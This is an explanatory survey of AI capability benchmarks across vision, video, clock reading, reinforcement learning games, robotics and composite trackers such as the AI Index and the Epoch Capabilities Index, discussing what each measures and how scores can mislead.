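Some evaluators now let models use tools to examine images. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on 161 tasks involving scientific images and lets them run code and inspect the images. Each model tries every task three times, and only tasks it gets right all three times count toward its score. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 103 tasks, or 64%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT. Tests in which a model operates a computer from screenshots also depend on vision, but they score the finished job.

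### General models on the classic tasks

Questions can include a version of a classic task without testing the task itself. For example, a model can correctly answer a multiple-choice question about whether a dog is in the top left or bottom right of a picture without being able to draw a tight box around the dog. General-Bench is an exception because it keeps the original output formats.

Ramachandran and colleagues tested general-purpose models on six standard vision tasks: classification, detection, semantic segmentation, grouping, depth and surface normals. The models could only write text, so the researchers broke each task into questions with short answers. For detection, they first asked the model to list the objects in the image. They then cut the image into a grid, asked which squares contained part of a given object, discarded the rest and repeated this until only the object remained.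 For depth, they divided the image into small regions and asked which of two regions was closer to the camera. An algorithm then used many such comparisons to rank all the regions by distance.

This method limits how precise an answer can be, so the researchers also tested specialist vision models using the same steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best among the general models on four of the six tasks.

| Task and measure | GPT-4o | Specialist, same steps | Specialist, unrestricted |
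|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy on ImageNet | 77.2% | not given | 90.9% |
| Detection, average precision at 50% overlap | 60.6 | 90.1 | 91.3 |
| Detection, average precision at 75% overlap | 32.0 | 52.8 | 86.2 |
| Semantic segmentation, mean overlap | 44.9 | 60.6 | 65.5 |
| Grouping, mean overlap | 59.1 | 72.4 | 80.9 |
| Depth, rank correlation | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Left- and right-facing surfaces, rank correlation | -0.14 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

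GPT-4o trailed the specialists on every task, by the most on geometry. The negative correlation in the last row means that GPT-4o tended to confuse surfaces facing left with surfaces facing right. At the strict 75% threshold for detection, though, more than half of the gap with the unrestricted specialist is due to the coarse method, since the specialist loses 33 points when it follows the same steps.

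The specialists also had an advantage because researchers had built some of them for the datasets in the test. A fairer comparison is 4M-21, a vision model trained for these kinds of task, which the researchers ran without adapting it to the dataset. It scored 59.5 on detection at 50% overlap, about the same as GPT-4o, but did much better at the stricter threshold.

The table also shows higher scores than an ordinary user would get. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly for the coordinates of a box, its detection score at 50% overlap was 17.7 instead of 60.6. They describe their method as a way to measure ability and don't recommend it for practical use. Their tasks were also narrower than usual, with only one object of each kind in the detection images, 100 images in the depth test, and no tracking.

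The results support the claim that question answering leaves out much of classic vision. Models that were good at answering questions about images did only moderately well on the classic tasks, and their question-answering scores did little to predict their trouble with geometry. The study tested models from 2025 or earlier, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 were already considerably better at geometry than GPT-4o.

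Later evidence on geometry is mixed. Understanding AI's June 2026 newsletter article *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* tested new models on image problems that had stumped the best models a year earlier. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many of them, but the writer still judged their geometric reasoning to be about as good as young children's.

Models do better on Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, in which an agent draws floor plans of 50 apartments, each from about 20 photographs of the interior. On a scale from 0 for random plans to 1 for perfect ones, Gemini 4 Carbon and the human baseline both score 0.586. The score measures how the rooms connect, so a plan can score well even if its distances are inaccurate.

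### Video

MVBench (2023) tests whether models understand what changes over time in a video. Its 20 tasks are adapted from still-image tasks so that a single frame is not enough to answer the questions. For example, asking where an object is became asking which way it is moving. The questions are multiple-choice and were generated automatically from the labels in existing video datasets.

One of the 20 tasks comes close to tracking. The model watches someone hide an object and shuffle the containers, then chooses where the object ended up. A system can get this right without following every movement, by seeing only the last swap clearly and guessing well. Classic tracking tests score the object's predicted position in each frame, which shows when a system loses the object.

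In early 2026, according to Stanford HAI, the best MVBench score was 74.1%, shared by two models, and the fifteenth-best was 51.1%. None of the top fifteen was a flagship model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so 74.1% is probably well below the best score anyone could achieve.

Video-MMMU tests whether a model can learn from a lecture. It has 300 educational videos in 30 subjects, averaging over eight minutes each. Separate questions check whether the model picked up details, understood the idea, and can apply it to a new case. The benchmark also measures how much answers improve after the video. Human experts scored 33.1 on this measure, and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 15.6. About a third of the models did worse after watching.

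The gap in overall accuracy was smaller (66% for the best model and 74.4% for people), which shows that a model can score well on the questions without learning much from the videos. Most of the models compared are from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may learn more. For science and engineering, Video-MMMU reuses questions from MMMU and its harder successor to test whether models can apply what they learned, so good results on Video-MMMU and MMMU are not fully independent evidence.

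### Generating images and video

Image generation benchmarks test whether a system can produce a picture from a description. No single picture is correct, so evaluators can ask people which picture they prefer, use another AI model as a judge, or restrict the request to something they can check.

Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, took the last approach, asking 52 image generators for pictures of three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. Watches in advertisements almost always show 10:10, and when he didn't specify a time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. The 20 current models got all three clocks right in 34% of images when he gave the times in digits, 30% when he described the positions of the hands in words, and 75% when he supplied a drawing of a reference dial. As with Humanity's First Exam, these scores are lower than an average over single clocks would be,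 because every answer must be right.

VBench-2.0 evaluates generated video more broadly. It scores human figures, creativity, control, physics and common sense, using AI judges and specialised detection programs that its makers checked against human preferences. Stanford HAI reports that Google's Veo 3 led in early 2026 with 66.7%, followed by Vidu Q1 with 62.7%. The total combines these scores, so a model that makes attractive videos in which water flows uphill might match one that gets the physics right but makes dull videos. The AI judges may also overlook the same visual details that question-answering models miss.

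A 2025 Google DeepMind study, summarised by Stanford HAI, tested the video model Veo 3 on tasks its developers had not specifically trained it for. The researchers gave it an image and a written instruction, and treated the resulting video as the answer. They tried 62 tasks informally and measured performance on seven, generating over 18,000 videos. Veo 3 could find the edges of objects, separate objects from their background, simulate how objects float and solve mazes. It did better than Veo 2 on all seven measured tasks, but specialist models still did better than Veo 3 on most individual tasks.

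If this approach develops, classic vision tasks could return to the testing of general models, because a video generator can draw a segmentation map instead of describing it in text. Precision is still a problem. When Ramachandran and colleagues tested GPT-4o's image generation on their tasks, it added objects that weren't there and moved others out of place. The Veo study also came from the company that makes Veo, which had a reason to look for impressive abilities, and its informal list of 62 tasks gives little information about how often the model fails at each.

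### ClockBench

Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025 to test whether models can read analogue clocks. It has 180 clocks and 720 questions. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* describes four types of question. The model has to say whether the clock shows a possible time and, if so, what the time is. It also has to add or subtract time, rotate one hand by a given angle, and convert the time to another time zone.

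At launch, the best of eleven models read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, while five people averaged 89.1%. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports a median error of three minutes for people and one hour for the best model. Grok 4 classified 63.3% of the clocks as invalid, although only 37 of the 180 showed impossible times.

In Stanford HAI's highlights, the best model scores 50.1% on ClockBench and people score 90.1%, while its chart for March 2026 gives 50.6% and 90.7%. In the same report, two models with high MMMU scores read clocks poorly. Gemini 3.1 Pro led MMMU with 88.2% but read 32.2% of the clocks correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.9% on MMMU and 8.9% on ClockBench.

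A broad suite that includes clock reading could still hide a model's failure at it. In a plain average over MEGA-Bench's 505 tasks, failing one task completely would lower a model's score by at most 0.2 points. Readers would have to check the scores for individual tasks, and 16 items give only a rough estimate of each. ClockBench can detect the failure because all 720 of its questions are about clocks, but someone has to suspect a weakness before building a benchmark for it.

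The gap has since narrowed. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, reported in September that GPT-5.6 Sol Max read 66.7% of the clocks correctly, against 90.7% for people. Part of the rise from 13.3% at launch may come from changes to the test. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 5.6% at launch, according to The Decoder, but 8.3% on a later ClockBench leaderboard. That 2.7-point difference explains very little of the overall rise.

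Other clock tests give reason to be cautious about this improvement. In *State Beyond Appearance* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro read 22% of clean clock images to within a minute. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, scored 16.8%, which rose to 67.2% after the researchers applied a method they designed for reading dials. Stanford HAI also describes a study in which models trained on 5,000 artificial clock images improved on familiar styles of clock but not on real photographs or dials with unusual features. Developers have a reason to train for clocks now that the weakness is well known, so a better clock score may be weaker evidence about a model's eyesight in general than the original failure was.

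## Which reinforcement learning tasks are tested?

In a reinforcement learning task, each action changes the situation the system faces next, so evaluators need an environment instead of a list of questions. Most of these environments are video games or robot simulations.

### How a game becomes a test

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) describes software that lets a program play games made for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. One of these games is Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks.

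An agent is a system that acts in an environment. At each step it receives an observation, which in Breakout is a picture of the screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high. It then chooses one of the 18 actions the joystick allows (nine positions, each with or without the button). The reward is the change in the game's score, so it is positive when the ball breaks a brick and zero otherwise. An episode is one complete game. The agent's result is its total reward, usually averaged over many episodes.

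The goal in every Atari game is a high score, but the games are hard for different reasons. In Breakout, the reward arrives soon after the shot that earned it. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes games where the reward comes much later. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may have to take hundreds of actions before it sees any reward. In Skiing, it loses five seconds for each gate it misses but receives its only reward at the bottom of the slope, so it has to work out which of its many movements were mistakes.

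A high score also doesn't always mean that an agent played as the game's designers intended. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that an agent can get stuck in a loop of small rewards and ignore what a human player would consider the main goal. In Tennis, Bellemare and colleagues found that the best policy they tried was to do nothing, because an agent that does not play loses no points.

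Researchers usually apply the same learning method to every game but train a separate agent from scratch on each one. A result on 57 games therefore comes from 57 agents, and the one that has mastered Breakout can't play Pong. Such a result is good evidence of how widely a method works, but much weaker evidence of whether a single system can do many things, which is the question for general-purpose AI.

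### What the main suites vary

| Suite | Contents | What changes between tests | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade Learning Environment | 57 Atari games in the usual set | The game | The screen format and joystick |
| Procgen | 16 simple video games | The levels of each game | The rules of each game |
| DeepMind Control Suite | Simulated bodies, such as a walker and a fish | The body and the movement | The scoring scale |
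| Meta-World | 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm | The object and what to do with it | The arm and its controls |
| NetHack | One very long game | The dungeon | The rules |

Bellemare and colleagues chose the Atari games with unusual care. They started with the 381 games listed on Wikipedia and kept the 123 that had their own page and a single-player mode, ran in the software, and were neither adult-themed nor prototypes. They then drew 50 of these at random as test games. Because of the random draw, which few language or vision suites use, the 50 games represent a clearly defined population, though it includes only well-documented Atari games. Bellemare and colleagues also liked that outside companies had made the games, since researchers couldn't have shaped them to suit their own methods.

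They tuned their methods on five other games before the final test. Keeping these games separate was useful because one of the five methods, which tried to recognise objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the tuning games but much worse on the rest. Machado and colleagues found that later researchers had applied the split inconsistently. Some tuned their methods on the whole suite, and some tuned them separately for each game. Researchers now usually use a set of 57 games, although *Atari-5* (2022) proposes a subset of five to represent all of them.

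The original Atari console had no source of randomness, so the same actions always led to the same game. An agent could get a high score by memorising a good sequence of moves, without using the screen image. Machado and colleagues recommended "sticky actions", where the software sometimes ignores the agent's new choice and repeats its previous action. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) sets the chance of a repeat at 25%.

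### Procgen and unseen levels

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes sticky actions as a superficial fix because agents still see nearly identical situations over and over. It introduces Procgen, a suite of 16 Atari-style games. A program generates the levels, varying the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear, so researchers can train an agent on one set of levels and test it on others.

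Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents with small training sets did much better on the levels they had practised than on new ones. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

They also ran an experiment that roughly copied Atari's fixed order, with the agent always starting on the same level and moving to the next when it succeeded. In most games it became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers put the levels in random order, they found it had learned almost nothing about the game in general. An Atari score alone can't rule out that an agent is merely memorising, though this experiment doesn't prove that Atari agents do so.

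Procgen mostly tests seeing and reacting, because its designers deliberately kept the need for memory low and made the games learnable without special exploration methods. It also tests agents on new levels of games they have trained on, rather than on new games. For a 2020 competition, described in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the organisers created four extra games and reserved them for evaluating the entries.

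### Simulated bodies and robot arms

The DeepMind Control Suite (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) tests physical control. It separates a domain, which is a simulated body, from a task, which is something the agent has to do with that body. One domain is a cart with a pole hinged on top. In one of its tasks, the pole starts upright and the agent has to keep it there. In another, the pole starts hanging down and the agent has to swing it up and then keep it upright. This resembles the distinction Thórisson and colleagues draw between environments and tasks.

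The agent sets the strength of each motor to any value in a range, rather than pressing buttons. At each step it gets a reward between 0 and 1 depending on how close it is to the goal, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so nearly every task has a score from 0 to 1,000. There is no human baseline, because people can't control a simulated humanoid by setting 21 joint motors many times a second.

Because Tassa and colleagues couldn't ask people to check that the Control Suite's tasks were possible, they ran several learning agents on every task and revised the designs. They put tasks that at least one agent solved into the benchmark and the rest into an extra set. The benchmark's first edition therefore could not show which physical tasks were beyond the methods of its day. Humanity's Last Exam has the opposite bias, because its organisers kept only the questions that models failed. Some of the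 Control Suite's tasks have since become too easy, and *V-Simba* (2026), a paper on learning control from images, uses 18 medium and hard tasks and leaves out the easy ones.

Some of the tasks are also very similar. The humanoid's stand, walk and run tasks differ only in target speed (0, 1 and 10 metres per second). *Meta-World* (2019) criticises a common test of the time for treating different running speeds of one simulated robot as different tasks. Practising on such a narrow set can't be expected to help a system learn something entirely new more quickly.

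Meta-World has 50 tasks for one robot arm, such as opening a drawer or taking an object apart. Its score is the average success rate. *Meta-World+* (2025) describes two main ways researchers use the benchmark. In the multi-task version, one agent learns 10 or all 50 tasks and is scored on those same tasks, with objects and goals in varying positions. In the other version, an agent trains on 10 or 45 tasks and then has to adapt to five it hasn't seen. This is a much better test of generality, but it has so few test tasks that failing one completely lowers the score by 20 percentage points.

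Meta-World also has a version with only one kind of task. *METTA* (2026) reports that this version hides the location of the goal, so the agent has to find it over several attempts. A paper could accurately report that its agent "adapts to new tasks in Meta-World" after testing it only on pushing objects to different places. Even the broader versions use the same robot arm and controls for every task.

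### NetHack and long play

*The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turns NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, into a reinforcement learning test. The game requires decisions over a much longer time than Breakout, which rewards quick reactions. The player explores more than fifty levels of monsters, traps and useful objects to retrieve an amulet and escape with it. The game generates a new dungeon each time, so memorising a route doesn't help, and a player whose character dies has to start from the beginning.

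Winning a game of NetHack takes tens of thousands of moves, and an early choice that seems harmless, such as eating the wrong thing or using up a wand, can matter hours later. In a 2021 competition, hand-written programs scored clearly higher than agents that had learned to play, and no entry came close to finishing the game.

### The human-normalised score

Raw scores from different games can't be averaged sensibly. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 on average and a professional human tester scored 30.5. In Crazy Climber, random play scores 10,780.5. These reference figures, which researchers have reused for years, appear in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). The human-normalised score puts each game on a common scale:

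human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random play gets 0% and the human tester gets 100%. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and the human 30.5, so an agent that scores 16.1 gets (16.1 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 50%, and one that scores 400 gets about 1,380%. The maximum in Pong is much lower, because a game ends when one side has 21 points and an agent can win by at most 21. Random play loses by 20.7 points on average and the human wins by 14.6, so a perfect agent gets only 118%.

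When researchers combine scores from several games into one number, a single very high score can dominate the mean. Suppose an agent scores 10%, 20%, 50%, 120% and 2,000% on five games, where 100% is the human's score. The mean is 2,200 / 5 = 440%, although the agent is worse than the human on three of the five. The median, the middle score, is 50%. If the best score doubled to 4,000%, the mean would rise to 840% and the median would stay the same.

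The median describes this agent better, but it can miss large changes in individual scores. If the agent scored 0% on its two worst games, the median would still be 50%. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). This measure drops the bottom and top quarters of the results and averages the rest. The nearest equivalent here is to drop the lowest and highest of the five scores, which gives an average of 63%.

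Another option is to count any score above 100% as 100%, which gives a mean of 56% in the example. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report this capped mean for two DeepMind agents, the earlier MuZero and Agent57, which was the first to beat the human baseline on all 57 games.

| Measure over 57 games | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,382% |
| Capped mean | 100% | 89.9% |
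| Games above the human baseline | 57 | 51 |
| 5th percentile | 117% | 0.03% |

MuZero is ahead on both of the usual measures, but it did no better than random play on its worst games. It scored over 27,000% on one game, Beam Rider. The capped mean and the 5th percentile are much more informative about how many kinds of game a method can handle.

Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 Atari games within its first 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion to pass it on Skiing, about 41 years of play at the console's normal speed of 60 frames a second. Agarwal and colleagues study a version of the benchmark called Atari 100k, which allows an agent only two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. A high score on one version is weak evidence of how well an agent would do on the other.

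An agent's score relative to humans also depends on which human is used. Bellemare and colleagues used a beginner who had never played Atari games. On Asterix the beginner averaged 620 and the best learning agent scored 987, or about 210% of the beginner's score after subtracting their random-play score from both. The professional tester behind the usual baseline scored 8,503, which puts the same agent at only about 9%. The testing rules differed somewhat, but this can't account for much of the gap. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* uses a still stricter baseline, human records, and reserves "superhuman" for scores above them.

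Luck affects the results too. Training the same method twice gives two different agents, and most researchers report only three to ten runs, because five runs on more than 50 games can take over 1,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor. Agarwal and colleagues trained five well-known methods 100 times each on Atari 100k. They found that the median score needed about 50 to 100 runs to become reliable, and that one method that had looked worse than another in published results may have been better. Some papers had also compared one agent's best score during training with other agents' final scores.

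Procgen doesn't have the problem with outliers. Cobbe and colleagues scale the scores for each game between a fixed minimum and maximum, and they use the plain mean because they designed the games to be similarly difficult.

### Gato

DeepMind's Gato was the main early attempt at one system for language, vision and control. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Zolna and colleagues, 2022) describes a single network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Gato turned words, pieces of images, button presses and joint movements into one kind of sequence and learned to predict what came next.

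Gato's 604 tasks were mostly control tasks, many from suites described above, including Atari, Procgen, the Control Suite and Meta-World. On about 450 of the 604, Gato reached at least half the score of the expert agents it had learned from. This was impressive for one set of weights, but well short of the specialist experts. Gato learned mainly by imitating recorded play, with little or no reinforcement learning.

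The count of 604 tasks reflects Gato's range in control more than in language or vision, because each variation of a simulated room or body can add a task, while all of conversation adds very little. "A Generalist Agent" scores Gato on the control tasks but mostly just shows examples of its conversations and captions.

### Games as tests of language models

Language models have since become the main general-purpose systems, and evaluators have returned to games to test them. Unlike the Atari agents, a language model usually plays without training on the game. It receives a description or picture of the situation, replies with a move, and repeats this until the episode ends.

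BALROG (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on six existing game environments, ranging from simple tasks in a small grid to NetHack, and gives partial credit for progress. At its release, models did fairly well on the easy games, but none got further than 2% on NetHack. Several models did worse when they received pictures of the game as well as text, which fits the perception errors found in other vision tests. Current models are far stronger than the 2024 models tested.

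Kaggle, which Google owns, opened its Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess tournament between eight language models. OpenAI's o3 won by beating xAI's Grok 4 in the final. The models couldn't use a chess program, so the tournament tested their own play. This kind of test can't become saturated in the usual way, because it gets harder as the opponents get stronger. But winning shows only that a model is better than the others, and a specialised chess program would easily have beaten all eight.

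ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. The system has to find out by trial and error how each game works and what counts as winning. This makes ARC-AGI-3 closer in aim to Meta-World's held-out tasks than to chess, which is covered at length in models' training data.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen quickly. At its release in March 2026, the best score among leading models was 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation's July 2026 post *Claude Opus 5* reports a score of 30.2% for that model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports two results for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

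The two results come from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The higher score comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps from earlier in the game. Memory matters a great deal in these games because a system that forgets what it tried twenty moves ago has to discover the same rule again.

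The foundation uses 62.7% to compare models, which seems right because the standard harness keeps everything but the model fixed. The 99.9% is better evidence of what a customer could get from Astra with suitable software. It would be a mistake to compare the 99.9% with another company's score on the standard harness, or to read the jump from 62.7% to 99.9% as progress over time.

### Robots

RLBench is a widely used test of robotic manipulation, with tasks such as picking up objects, stacking them and operating simple mechanisms. Stanford HAI reports that the best method, EquAct, succeeded 89.4% of the time as of January 2026, up from about 48% for the best method in 2022. The figure comes from a standard selection of 18 of RLBench's 100 tasks, with 100 demonstrations of each. The tasks are short and take place in a controlled simulation.

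Success rates fall steeply when tasks get longer and the surroundings more varied. On BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulation of household chores, the best team in a 2025 competition fully completed 12.4% of tasks. That result and the success rate near 90% on another robotics benchmark come from different robots and methods, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much harder housework is. But a rate near 90% on that benchmark doesn't show that robots can do most of what people would want from them at home.

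EquAct is a specialist method, while ResponsibleRobotBench comes closer to testing general-purpose models. Its 23 multi-stage tasks involve electrical, fire, chemical and human hazards. The robot succeeds only if it finishes the task and meets the safety conditions, and it may need to ask a person for help. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.64, and the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.40. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models could do.

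Developers have begun to build general models for robots. Stanford HAI describes systems that turn camera images and written instructions directly into motor commands. One family, from the company Physical Intelligence, can fold laundry on different robots without retraining for each. These systems are hard to compare because laboratories use different hardware, rooms change, and there are many acceptable ways to fold a shirt. Simulations avoid these problems but leave out much of what makes the tasks hard.

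### What general models are not tested on

Fast control is probably the clearest gap. The agents that Bellemare and colleagues tested chose an action 12 times a second. A language model that thinks for several seconds before each move can play only games that pause until it moves, such as chess, NetHack and those in ARC-AGI-3. Its scores on these games are therefore almost no evidence of whether it could catch a falling cup or steer a car. Specialised systems do drive cars, and Waymo's were providing about 450,000 trips a week by late 2025, but those systems don't also do language tasks such as writing letters.

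Evaluators rarely test whether a general model gets better with long practice. Atari benchmarks measure how well a method learns over millions or billions of frames. Tests of language models usually keep the model fixed and give it one episode at a time, so it can improve only by using what it remembers from that episode. ARC-AGI-3 tests this kind of quick learning, but not the kind of improvement a person makes over months in a new job.

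Useful control problems outside games are also missing from the standard suites. *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Soemers, Samothrakis et al., 2024) notes that the common suites are mostly games and simulations with fairly little direct effect on the world. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to steering high-altitude balloons, managing power grids and controlling the plasma in fusion reactors, but each project needed its own simulator and a lot of specialist engineering. A general model's benchmark scores therefore don't show how well it would do such work.

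## Which benchmarks do the capability trackers combine?

Most people follow AI progress through a capability tracker or a composite index rather than individual benchmarks. The people who run a tracker choose its benchmarks, so they can leave out a task even if good benchmarks for it exist. Early trackers were meant to cover the whole field, including vision, speech and games. The best-known composite indexes today consist mostly of text and coding tests.

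### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's notebook

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, started an early broad tracker in 2017. EFF explained in its launch post that it wanted to know which types of AI it needed to deal with on legal, political and safety questions. It took results from blog posts, review articles and websites about single subfields, and filled gaps from research papers.

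Eckersley and Nasser (2017), in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, arranged the results in a public notebook with three levels. The top level consists of problems, such as recognising what is in a picture. Each problem has metrics, usually scores on a dataset, and each metric has measurements, which are the results of individual systems on given dates. The problems cover chess and Atari games, vision, written language, speech, music, safety, fairness and privacy.

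The notebook could include problems that had no metric. For instance, Eckersley and Nasser listed learning an important fact from a single example, although they had no test for it. This let readers see which problems nobody was measuring. A tracker built only from scores can't show that, because it leaves out tasks without a benchmark.

One of the notebook's metrics, which Eckersley and Nasser marked as unsolved, was to solve every other solved problem in the document with a single system. This was a sensible addition, because a long list of solved problems shows that the field is making progress, but not that any one system is general. Today's composite indexes improve on such a list by rating single models, but they cover a much narrower range of problems than the notebook.

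The notebook relied on volunteers for new results, and nobody has updated it since 2017. EFF also supplied data for the first edition of Stanford's AI Index, according to Stanford News (2017).

### Papers With Code

Papers With Code, a website that began in 2018, was a much larger attempt to list everything. It linked research papers to their code and sorted their results into leaderboards by task. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) used its data in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* to study how well benchmarks represented different kinds of AI task. They covered only vision and language, so their counts don't include reinforcement learning.

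| | Language | Vision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks with at least one result | 1,318 | 2,447 | 3,765 |
| Benchmarks with results at three or more dates | 661 | 1,274 | 1,935 |
| Tasks with at least one result | 346 | 601 | 947 |
| Tasks with results at three or more dates | 197 | 386 | 583 |

Almost two thirds of the benchmarks were for vision. Researchers were following far fewer tasks than the site listed. For 364 of the 947 tasks, the site had results from fewer than three dates, which is too few to show a trend. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the rest combined.

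Papers With Code also missed many results. Ott and colleagues picked 20 datasets at random, found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them, and read a sample of 365. Of these, 14 reported a new record, which suggests about 291 record-setting papers among all 7,595. Papers With Code had 95, or about a third. Because 14 is a small number, the true share could plausibly be from about 20% to 55%.

Even a more complete site would not have shown which important tasks had no benchmark. Ott and colleagues argue that finding these tasks requires starting from what people need, and they cite their earlier study of what doctors and other clinicians wanted AI to do. The clinicians' most urgent requests included help with documentation and administration, which had no benchmarks.

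Ott and colleagues recommended that makers of new benchmarks set up their leaderboards on Papers With Code. Meta, which owned the site, shut it down in July 2025. Coursera reports that the data remains public and that several platforms have tried to replace the site. One of them, CodeSOTA, says in *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* that the old address now redirects to the AI platform Hugging Face and that nobody maintains the leaderboards. A Hugging Face employee, nielz_r, described on the forum Hacker News an attempt to revive the site with AI agents that read papers and build leaderboards, while he checks the results himself. This could make a broad tracker much cheaper to run, but it would still record only the tasks that researchers choose to test.

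### The AI Index

Stanford's AI Index discusses a selection of benchmarks under headings in each annual report, without combining them into a total score. The headings therefore show which tasks the editors thought worth following that year.

Stanford HAI used to list reinforcement learning among the areas it tracks. Its *Technical Performance* (2022) lists vision, language, speech, recommendation, reinforcement learning, hardware and robotics. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) still had a reinforcement learning section, but the only benchmark there was Procgen, a suite of 16 simple video games. In the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), the overview of technical performance lists reinforcement learning last among the capabilities. The 2026 edition has no reinforcement learning heading, so the editors dropped it in either the 2025 or the 2026 edition.

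| Area | 2023 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Classification, face recognition, deepfake detection, human poses, segmentation, object detection, generation, visual reasoning | MMMU, clock reading, human votes on a vision leaderboard |
| Video | Recognising activities | MVBench, Video-MMMU, video generation |
| Language | Understanding, summarisation, inference, sentiment, MMLU, translation | MMLU-Pro, human votes, document retrieval, calling software tools, text embedding |
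| Speech | Speech recognition | No heading |
| Reinforcement learning | Procgen | No heading |
| Agents | No heading | GAIA, OSWorld, WebArena, MLE-bench, CyBench, τ-bench |
| Robots and vehicles | No heading | RLBench, BEHAVIOR-1K, self-driving cars |
| Professional fields | No heading | Software, mathematics, finance, law |

Agent and robot benchmarks also contain reinforcement learning tasks, which makes the loss of the heading less serious. The six agent benchmarks and two robot benchmarks in the 2026 edition cover much more than Procgen did. For example, OSWorld tests agents on computer tasks across several operating systems. An agent might have to open a spreadsheet, change a number and save the file, and each click changes what it sees next. Stanford HAI reports that the best OSWorld score rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human performance.

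The chapter no longer includes Procgen, which tests whether practice at a game carries over to new levels, or most of the classic vision tasks. Saturation explains some of these omissions. The best ImageNet classifier improved by only 0.1 points in 2022, and leading face recognition systems had error rates below 1% on every dataset but one. Saturation doesn't explain the absence of deepfake detection, because the best system in the 2023 edition scored 78 on a measure where guessing gets 50 and perfect detection gets 100.

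The 2026 edition also has a chart that compares the best models with people on 11 benchmarks. It divides each year's best score by the human score, so a model that scores 66% where people score 72% appears at 92%. Eight of the benchmarks test language, mathematics, science or programming, counting OSWorld because its instructions are written. The other three are ImageNet, MMMU and a test of questions about images.

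The chart includes no games or physical tasks, so it can show models catching up with people on almost every benchmark in a year when robots still failed at most household chores.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, argues that any single benchmark gives only a narrow picture and saturates too quickly to track progress for long. Google DeepMind funded the paper, but the index is Epoch AI's own product.

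The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes as capability moves away from that point.

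Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score about 72% on ARC-AGI, since 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) is about 0.97 and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.97)) is about 0.72. The same model should score about 59% on WeirdML.

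The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate a model's capability from its score, so models that took different tests can be compared. A model that scores 72% on ARC-AGI has an estimated capability of about 150, and one that scores 39% on WeirdML has about 140. Three extra percentage points on WeirdML would raise the second model's estimate by about 1.6 points, while three extra on ARC-AGI would raise the first model's by only 0.7. The same error in a score therefore changes the estimate less on a test with a steeper slope, and such tests have more influence on the index.

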